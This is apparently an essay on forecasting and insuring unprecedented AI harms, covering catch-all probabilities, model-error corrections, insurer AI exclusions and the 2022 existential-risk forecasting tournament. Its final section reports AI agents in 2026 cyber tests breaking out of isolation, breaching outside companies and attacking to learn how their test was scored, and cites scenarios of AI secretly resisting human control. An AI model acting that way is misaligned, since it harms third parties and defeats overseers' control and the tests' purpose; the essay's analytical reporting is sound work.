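Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) write in *Dark Speculation* that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when the set of outcomes is itself uncertain, as they think it is for harm from advanced AI. This is a little too strong, because a forecaster can make the list complete by describing the outcomes broadly. Either AI will cause a loss of more than $100 billion in 2030 or it won't, and those two outcomes include every mechanism that nobody has imagined. However, a forecaster who gives the loss a 2% chance may have little evidence for that number, and a government can't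 learn from it which systems to protect.

### What "something else" can and cannot do

The analyst could also allow for an unlisted cause by adding a catch-all entry. If she gives "something else" 10% and reduces the other causes in proportion, she has 45% for a software fault, 27% for a cyberattack and 18% for a power cut. People can bet on "something else", provided they fix the list beforehand and agree that the bet pays out if investigators find a cause that was not on it. Someone who made many such lists could check whether "something else" happened about as often as they expected.

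People may also have evidence about how large the entry should be. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, point out that people don't control which possibilities they are unaware of, but seem to learn where surprises are more likely. A bank that installs a new kind of AI system should expect more surprises than one that has run the same software for twenty years.

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a register holds 200 serious AI incidents and 14 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 14/200, or 7%. A register with many one-off incidents suggests that there are more kinds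 to come.

The method assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, which is doubtful if AI systems are changing quickly. The estimate also depends on how finely the register divides incidents into kinds. The 7% is the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, not that it will be a catastrophe.

Even when the analyst gives the catch-all "something else" a reasonable probability, such as 10%, she can't say what evidence to expect if it is true. Suppose the payment system slows down at the same minute every day before it stops, and each of her three listed causes would produce this pattern 1% of the time. If unlisted causes would also produce it 1% of the time, the probability of "something else" stays at 10%. If they would produce it half the time, the probability rises to 85%. She has no basis for choosing between 1% and 50%, although such an odd pattern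 is a good reason to look for causes she has missed.

The other weakness is that nobody can say how much harm an unlisted event would do, and it might even be beneficial. An analyst needs both the probability and the size of a loss to calculate an expected loss. Karni and Vierø (2014) include the value that people place on consequences they can't describe in their model of choice, so they can represent someone who expects surprises to be bad, or good. But that person still needs some reason for the expectation.

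### Changing beliefs when a possibility appears

Economists and philosophers have also studied what people should do after they discover a new possibility. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start with a person's possible actions and the consequences they know about. A complete description of the world must then specify what each action would lead to. If a bank can install an AI system or keep its old one, and each may work or fail, there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible descriptions. If the bank then learns that either system may work but leak customers' data, there are 3 × 3 = 9. With ten actions, the same discovery would raise the number from 1,024 to 59,049.

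One of their historical examples is Christopher Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back or drowning, but could not have considered finding a continent unknown to Europeans. A person can also know all the actions and consequences and still miss a connection between them. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that one contributed to the other. Many unlisted effects of AI may be of this kind, since supervisors know the banks and the suppliers but can't see all the connections between them.

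Karni and Vierø's rule is that a new possibility should take probability from the old ones in proportion to how likely each already was. This is the reverse of ordinary updating, in which a person who rules out a possibility divides its probability among the others in proportion. If the analyst had no catch-all and now gives a flood of AI transactions 10%, the other causes fall from 50%, 30% and 20% to 45%, 27% and 18%. A software fault remains two and a half times as likely as a power cut. The rule doesn't determine what probability the new possibility should get.

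In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that this rule does not hold in general, and defend a more restricted one. Suppose two banks' systems fail in the same minute. An investigator puts the probability of an attack at 90% and of an accident at 10%, because two unrelated faults are unlikely to happen together. A colleague then suggests that both banks use the same AI model, which its supplier had just changed. A failure caused by that change would also be an accident, so an accident should now seem much more likely relative to an attack. If the investigator kept the old ratio of nine to one, he would be ignoring what he had learned.

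A defender of the rule could reply that by "accident" the investigator meant "two unrelated faults", and that an attack is still nine times as likely as that. The answer therefore depends on how his old categories correspond to his new ones. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani by proposing to settle this correspondence before assigning probabilities.

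de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesian theory and its catch-alls. On her view, people who become aware of a possibility learn to make a finer distinction within what they already believed. An analyst with 10% on "something else" could divide it into 6% for a flood of AI transactions and 4% for other unlisted causes, without changing the rest. This is neat, and it gives her a reason to include the catch-all from the start. But the discovery may also convince her that 10% was far too low.

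Sometimes a discovery should change more than one entry. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out outcomes that people once thought possible. Schipper (2025) considers a person who is not fully confident in their original probabilities and may replace them altogether on becoming aware of something new. For example, a forecaster who learned that banks she had treated as independent all relied on one AI model would have to reconsider most of her estimates. She could use any of these theories only after making the discovery.

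### Correcting for a model that may be wrong

A forecaster can, however, allow in advance for the chance that a model has missed something. In 2008, when physicists were preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a safety report can only provide the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means "the argument is sound", the full probability is

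P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model puts the chance of an AI system shutting down a national power grid at one in a million. You think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the chance of a shutdown would then be 10%. The result is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the grid did shut down, you should be 99.9% sure that the model had a flaw and that you had not just witnessed a one-in-a-million event.

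Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that flawed arguments are common. A statistical study of biomedical journals estimated that editors would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Other papers contain errors that nobody notices or that are not serious enough for a retraction. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though a mistake can kill a patient. Even rare errors add up in a long argument. One safety analysis of an American collider had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

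A forecast can be wrong because of an error in the calculation, in the model, or in the theory behind the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They knew the relevant physics but applied it too narrowly. Lord Kelvin's error was in the theory. He estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody had yet discovered radioactive decay, so he did not allow for the heat it produces, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

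The hardest number to estimate is the probability of the disaster if the argument fails. In the power grid example, changing it from 10% to 0.1% lowers the formula's result from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. This probability has to cover all the ways to shut down a grid that the model has missed, including some that nobody has listed, and the formula provides no way to estimate how dangerous those are.

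The American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument for its safety. Physicists had been reassured by the Earth's long survival, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier limit of two in a billion. This is good evidence that experts overlook errors, but not that the danger usually turns out to be greater when someone finds one.

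When a model gives a probability of one in a million, doubt about the model should usually raise the estimate, because almost any alternative figure is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that, for arguments in general, doubt should lower an estimate as often as it raises it. No argument is ever certain, so people could use the formula to forbid anything, but Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces this problem. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong, both fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the chance of a shutdown falls from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000 (again assuming a 10% chance if both fail). The arguments must be independent, because two models that leave out the same connection between suppliers would fail together.

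The correction matters most when a risk estimate is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small, even if the collider is safe.

By contrast, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that people who warn of an AI disaster give probabilities that are far from tiny. If a model gives 5%, a 1% chance that the model is wrong hardly changes the answer (it becomes 5.05%, if the probability when the model is wrong is again 10%). But few people would trust any model of AI's effects on society to be 99% reliable. For someone who only half trusts a model, the answer depends heavily on what they believed before they had it.

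### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want to reduce the number of disasters that nobody has imagined. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. An event can move from unimagined to imagined, and then to observed, but they assume that it never moves back. If people waited for the unimagined disasters to happen, they would learn about each one by suffering it.

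Their alternative is a repeated exchange between storytellers and insurance underwriters, who decide whether to cover a risk and at what price. A team writes a detailed account of one AI catastrophe. Underwriters then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost, which government scenarios usually leave out. An agency combines these estimates with those for observed disasters, publishes the result, and commissions another story.

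The model for this is an exercise American insurers already carry out. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury asks them for data each year, and the 2024 request included an attack that had never happened. In the scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and releases radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Each insurer had to estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. It can do this because it knows which buildings and employers it covers in the area.

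The request covers the losses from the attack but not its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues also need the underwriters to estimate frequency, which is much harder for an event without precedent. The Atlanta exercise therefore supports only half of their proposal. AI also makes the losses harder to estimate, because a failure may spread through suppliers and have no geographic boundary.

They measure the benefit of speculation by comparing it with the work of an analyst who does not speculate. Suppose the underwriters expect an AI-related failure of the banking system once in 50 years, a frequency of 0.02 a year, with a loss of $50 billion each time. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If an analyst working unaided has a 40% chance of noticing the threat, her average error is

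(0.4 − 1) × 0.02 × $50 billion = −$0.6 billion a year.

She counts the full $1 billion when she notices the threat and nothing when she misses it, so on average she includes only $400 million of the expected loss. She also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If every failure costs exactly $50 billion, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $7.1 billion, but her average figures imply about $4.5 billion. An insurer that relied on her figures would hold too little money in reserve.

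This calculation assumes the underwriters' estimate is correct. If failures really happen once in 500 years, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The unaided analyst's average of $400 million is then too high, but closer to the truth than the underwriters' $1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues say that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. But adding scenarios to the list may not improve the estimate of the total loss.

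They accept that there is no "reality check" on losses from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Their model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that the errors average out to zero. That assumption would be reasonable if some underwriters guessed too high and others too low, but it fails if they all read the same alarming story or all leave out the same consequence.

To limit exaggeration, they keep the writers separate from the underwriters, who can give a dramatic story a very low frequency. This should help if the underwriters are sceptical, but in the model, anxious underwriters could raise the estimate enough for a regulator to prohibit or delay an AI system without good reason. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when few other estimates balance an extreme one.

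The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although attackers who find one weakness may use it repeatedly. An AI system acting against its developers' wishes might choose an action that people had not imagined, because they would be less prepared for it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for experts to share what they know. Above all, their estimate covers only events that have been observed or imagined. Each new scenario reduces the number of unimagined events, but no one can tell how many remain. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have speculated for a long time may become overconfident about how many are left.

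The practical benefit of the stories may lie in their details. In one, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A reader can look for points where somebody could have stopped him, such as when he questions the AI system or gains access to a laboratory. A government can act on those points without accepting the frequency the underwriters assign to such an attack, though the published story may also help an attacker.

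### How insurers have treated AI losses

Insurers already sell something like a catch-all. An "all-risks" policy covers every cause of loss it does not exclude, so its price includes causes nobody has thought of. Many ordinary business policies have covered AI losses this way, without mentioning AI. An AI exclusion takes a named source of loss out of the catch-all.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers remove generative AI claims from general liability policies.

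Other insurers limited their exposure. According to the same *Financial Times* report, QBE offered cover for fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's total limit. Chubb agreed to cover some AI losses but excluded widespread incidents, in which a fault in one model harms many customers at once.

A few insurers have priced narrower risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Such a drop in performance is closer to risk in the strict sense, because the insurer can test the system beforehand and measure how far its accuracy has fallen.

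The *Financial Times* report gave two different reasons for caution. An executive at Mosaic, a specialist insurer, regarded language models as too much of a black box, which makes the odds of a loss hard to estimate. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could pay a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but could not afford one mistake by an AI provider that led to as many as 10,000 losses at once. Losses on that scale would be a problem even if insurers knew the odds.

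Spitz, a futurist, and Desbiey, the head of foresight at the insurer AXA, argued in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in June 2025 that shocks increasingly interact, so past losses are a poorer guide to future ones. They think insurers should focus more on how bad an outcome could be than on how likely it is, and should help customers prevent losses as well as pay for them. *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, raises the idea of basing premiums on how resilient a customer is.

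Most of their evidence about insurability comes from climate change. Some people in the industry expect many climate risks to become uninsurable, while others think prevention and cooperation with governments can keep cover available. Prevention could also help with AI. An insurer might reasonably charge a hospital that can work without its AI supplier half as much as one with no backup. But the insurer still needs some estimate of how often outages happen to set the unprepared hospital's premium.

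### What a refusal to insure shows

An insurer may refuse to cover a loss even when it knows the odds exactly. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI fault. The expected total loss is $100 million a year. If the faults are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million, and the insurer can charge each firm a little over $10,000 a year.

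Now suppose all the firms use one AI model and suffer the loss together. The expected total is still $100 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer must pay $10 billion. If the insurer keeps that much capital available and its investors want an 8% annual return on it, the insurer needs another $800 million a year in premiums. Each firm would have to pay about $90,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. Most firms would decline, and the insurer might stop offering the policy.

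An insurer's refusal to cover AI is weak evidence that a loss is likely, or that nobody can estimate its probability, because the insurer may lack the capital or expect long disputes over what counts as AI. Chubb's exclusion suggests that correlation between losses is important, since Chubb was willing to cover some isolated losses. A refusal shows that an insurer with its own money at stake has not found a price it is willing to offer. The firms that use AI, the people it harms or the government will then have to bear the loss.

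The sale of a policy also doesn't show that anyone knows the odds. If an insurer charges $500,000 for a policy that pays at most $10 million, it expects to cover its claims as long as the chance of a full payout is below 5%. It doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1% or 4%, and it can change its terms the following year.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. In 2002 Congress required them to offer terrorism coverage again and promised that the government would pay most of their losses above a certain level. Insurers resumed selling it, although the chance of another attack was no easier to calculate than before.

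## How forecasts about AI have fared

People who forecast unprecedented shocks can't check their estimates against frequent outcomes, as car insurers can with a year or two of claims, so others have to judge them by their record on other questions. Defenders of subjective probability think that record is informative, because someone who weighs evidence well about elections and wars should do so reasonably well on a new subject. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the skill carries over to events with no close precedent. The best evidence on AI comes from the 2022 tournament, now partly scored, in which AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade one another.

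### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast individually, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the two counts are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions below.

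| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, while the median superforecaster put it at 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

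The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023 that the groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data, such as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened. This is roughly what Knight would have expected, since data lead people to similar estimates, and without data each person relies on their own judgement.

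Because nobody could be paid in 2100 for correctly forecasting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on questions beyond 2030 for predicting what the others would say. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave a median probability of 0.088% to AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. Both figures were far below the medians for their groups. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to one another. Predicting what a group believes is also a different skill from judging whether those beliefs are correct.

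The organisers chose the experts largely for their publications on one of the risks, so an "expert" was not necessarily an expert in machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, met nobody with substantial expertise in that field, although he dealt with only a small share of the participants. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

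### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These questions concerned AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant.

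Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they had given to what actually happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
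| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

When an event given a 2.3% chance happens, that alone proves little, because about one in every 43 such events should happen. Four misses are stronger evidence, but all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would have missed on all of them. If the four misses count as one surprise, the results favour the experts over the superforecasters by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the questions had been independent, the odds would have been about 65 to 1.

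Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Because the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, their better results on AI seem to reflect general optimism about technology more than special insight.

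Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations worse than the typical participant. This supports the defenders of subjective probability, because it shows that people differ in forecasting skill and that scoring can detect the difference. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak.

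Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change looks very accurate until a shock occurs, and it can't give any warning of one.

### Does short-run accuracy say who is right about 2100?

When the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help in judging the long-run estimates. If the people who did best on the early questions had clustered at the low or high end of those estimates, that would have been a reason to move towards them.

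That finding shows that accurate forecasters disagree about distant risks as much as inaccurate ones do, so a minister who listened only to the most accurate quarter would hear the same range of opinion. It doesn't show that accurate forecasters are no better than others at judging those risks, which nobody can test yet. The finding helps critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. It also helps advocates of imprecise probability, because selecting the most accurate forecasters is the obvious way to narrow the spread of estimates, and it doesn't narrow it.

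The benchmark results support the worried experts less than they might seem to, as the participants' own answers show. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. A typical superforecaster who took the recent results as proof that AGI was coming by 2070 would quadruple their estimate and still be below the experts' 2%. Most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do, and a mathematics test provides almost no evidence about that.

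In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to work together on questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group among them put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Working on such questions is a better use of these numbers than arguing over which is right, but it depends on both sides agreeing beforehand what each answer would mean.

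### Forecasts of economic and social effects

None of the 38 questions concerned AI's effects on the economy or on government. The tournament does include some questions of this kind, such as how many people in rich countries will be in the labour force and how much of American output will come from software and information services, but their answers won't be known until 2030. There is therefore almost no record of how well people forecast systemic effects, the effects governments most need to know about.

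Two older predictions show why a record of forecasting AI's capabilities can't substitute for a record of forecasting its effects on society. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By 2021 AI systems could match specialists on some kinds of scan, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists and many could not find enough. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. No one can judge that estimate right or wrong, because a job at high risk may survive and the period has no fixed end.

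The newest forecasts separate AI progress from its economic effects more carefully. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year, against the 2.0% that official and private forecasters usually assume for the medium term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14% chance and thought it could sharply raise growth and inequality and lead many people to leave the labour force.

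If these groups are underestimating AI again, their growth forecasts may also be too low. That depends on how quickly firms can turn a more capable system into more output, and the tournament did not test anyone's judgement of that.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs a three-year panel that repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and superforecasters about AI. In the round described in FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI here meant AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the organisers say that recent benchmark results suggest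 the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

That would repeat the mistake of 2022, this time after people had seen the earlier results. But benchmarks measure capability, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about a benchmark while being right that few occupations will change by a given date. The 2050 and 2047 figures also cannot yet be checked against outcomes.

The wording of the panel's questions has also caused trouble. Some questions require people to predict what the panel itself will later conclude. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an early report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers to one of these questions. A forecaster might be 30% sure that AI will transform the economy by 2030, but expect 60% of the panel to say it has. A reader who mistakes the second figure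 for the first will think the forecaster is twice as confident as they are.

### Forecasts made 25 years ago

Long-range forecasts on other subjects might be a better guide, but they are difficult to score. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts covering ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, because most were too vague to judge, the facts needed to check them were often missing, and the forecasters had rarely said how confident they were.

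In 1988 and 1997, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists for long-range probability forecasts, then waited to see what happened. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change. The team chose slow-moving matters that do sometimes change, to give forecasters a fair chance.

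Specialists on nuclear weapons forecast clearly better than well-educated generalists. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Their average squared error was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the generalists. The specialists also beat a rule that assigned every country the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders did no better than generalists, with an average squared error of 0.097 compared with 0.092, and errors on borders grew faster than errors on nuclear weapons as forecasts reached further ahead.

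Defenders of subjective probability can fairly cite the nuclear result, which anyone who says that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead has to explain. But the forecasters were choosing among about 20 known candidates for a kind of event that had happened several times before, which is very different from forecasting an unprecedented shock. There were also few forecasters, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, which could represent a belief of 3% or of 0.4%.

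The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which comes closer to the case of AI, since no two nuclear powers had ever fought one.

| Average chance of at least one nuclear weapon used in combat | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The specialists' figures are quite consistent with each other. A 5% chance in each decade implies a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance over a century, which matches their forecast. The other group's 13% per decade implies 75%, but they forecast 42%. These calculations are approximate because the figures are averages across people. The specialists also scored better, because no nuclear war had occurred by 2022. But the two groups give almost the same forecast for the next 75 years, so it makes little difference which one a government relies on for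 that period.

Tetlock and colleagues then asked what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists would have done worse, with an average squared error of 0.85 against 0.73. When the best forecasters are more dismissive of a danger than everyone else, the arithmetic guarantees that their scores on it will be better until it happens and much worse if it does. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were more dismissive of the danger from AI than the other group was.

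Squared error barely rewards forecasters for noticing a rare danger. Suppose a shock happens once in 50 years. A forecaster who says 2% every year has an average squared error of 0.0196, and one who says 0% every year has 0.0200. Tetlock and his coauthors recommend a logarithmic score for such events because it penalizes the second forecaster severely, although only after the shock has happened.

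### AI systems as forecasters

Some researchers now claim that language models forecast as well as superforecasters, or better. Most of these claims rest on backtesting, in which a system answers questions about events that are already over. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, is skeptical of the claims because the system may have learned the answer from text written after the event. In quarterly live contests from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, AI systems finished 11, 9, 18 and 20 points behind professional forecasters (zero would mean equal accuracy). The 9-point gap could be due to chance. Professionals are still ahead of every individual system on a current leaderboard.

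People also disagree about how soon AI will overtake superforecasters. In early 2026, FRI asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a running test of questions whose answers aren't yet known. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's blog post about the survey made superforecasters sound more confident in AI than the full report does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, though its objection may still be right.

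A system that won these contests would have shown skill at questions that close within months and mostly have precedents. Superforecasters have already shown that skill, and it did not resolve their disagreement with the experts. An AI forecaster's advantage is that it can answer many thousands of questions and so quickly build a long record on rare events. But forecasts from the same few models would miss the same things, as the simulated experts did in the cyber risk models.

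### How long it takes to tell 0.4% from 3%

Astral Codex Ten argued that if humanity survives to 2100, its survival will be little evidence about whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate of the chance of extinction by AI. The people who estimated 0.4% gave survival a probability of 99.6%, and those who estimated 3% gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by 0.996/0.97, or about 1.027 to 1. Someone who had considered both estimates equally credible should then give the lower one a probability of 50.7%.

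To reach odds of 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, we would need n independent and comparable cases in which nothing happened, where

(0.996 / 0.97)ⁿ ≥ 20.

The smallest n that works is 114. The same calculation for other pairs of estimates gives the following.

| Question | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Non-events needed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030, tournament | 0.01% | 0.35% | 880 |
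| AI extinction by 2100, tournament | 0.4% | 3% | 114 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, tournament | 2.13% | 12% | 29 |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, later project | 0.12% | 20% | 14 |

There is only one human species and one year 2100, so no one will ever collect 114 cases, or even 14. The first row also shows that people should conclude little if 2030 passes without an AI catastrophe.

Telling the two estimates apart could take more than 114 cases. If the true chance is 0.4%, there is still a 37% probability of at least one event in 114 cases. A single event would favour the higher estimate of 3% by 7.5 to 1 (3/0.4), and it would take another 77 cases without an event to offset that.

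Forecasts of smaller shocks can sometimes be checked sooner. Suppose two forecasters disagree in the same way about the yearly chance that an AI failure closes a country's banks for a day. If they follow 20 countries, they collect 114 country-years in under six years. This works only if failures in different countries are independent. If all 20 banking systems rely on the same AI model, a dependence that also makes such a shock dangerous, they will tend to fail together or not at all. Each year then counts as little more than one case, and checking the forecasts takes closer to a century.

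Forecasters can learn faster from warning signs to which they give middling probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each sign a 10% chance of appearing and another gives it 40%. If the signs are independent, three appearances would favor the second forecaster by at least 20 to 1, and eight absences would favor the first by at least as much. They would then know who understands the warning signs better, but the original question of who understands the disaster would remain open.

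The figures in the table also might not be what people believe. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The public's answers differed hugely depending on whether they were given as percentages or as "1 in X", which suggests that the format affected the figures.

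The figures 0.4% and 3% still differ in meaning, since they imply different bets and budgets. But Kay and King are right that no experience we have could show which is better founded. An adviser who reported only "somewhere between 0.4% and 3%" would leave out nothing that anyone could ever verify.

### The breaches of 2026

A recent event can also be used to test whether people foresaw a new kind of shock at all. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at computer attacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests,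 according to Anadolu Agency.

People had named much of this in advance. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey finished about ten months before the Hugging Face breach, Grey and Segerie (2025) define specification gaming as a system meeting its stated objective in an unexpected way that defeats what people intended. A system that goes after a test's scoring fits that definition. They also list automated cyberattacks, accidents in complicated systems, and risks from AI systems that interact in unexpected ways. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, published in June 2026, included AI systems that secretly resist human control.

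The forecasts were less successful on the timing, scale and form of the July breach. The survey's categories have no dates or probabilities, and they put cyberattacks under misuse, where a person intends the harm, which nobody did in July. Grey and Segerie do warn that most real cases will combine several categories, as this one did, but that would have been little help to someone deciding which company's defences to check. GO-Science put its uncontrolled systems in a scenario where AI progressed much faster than in its others. The cyber risk models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 started from human attackers and set the contribution of unmodelled routes to zero, so they excluded a breach that began inside a developer's own test.

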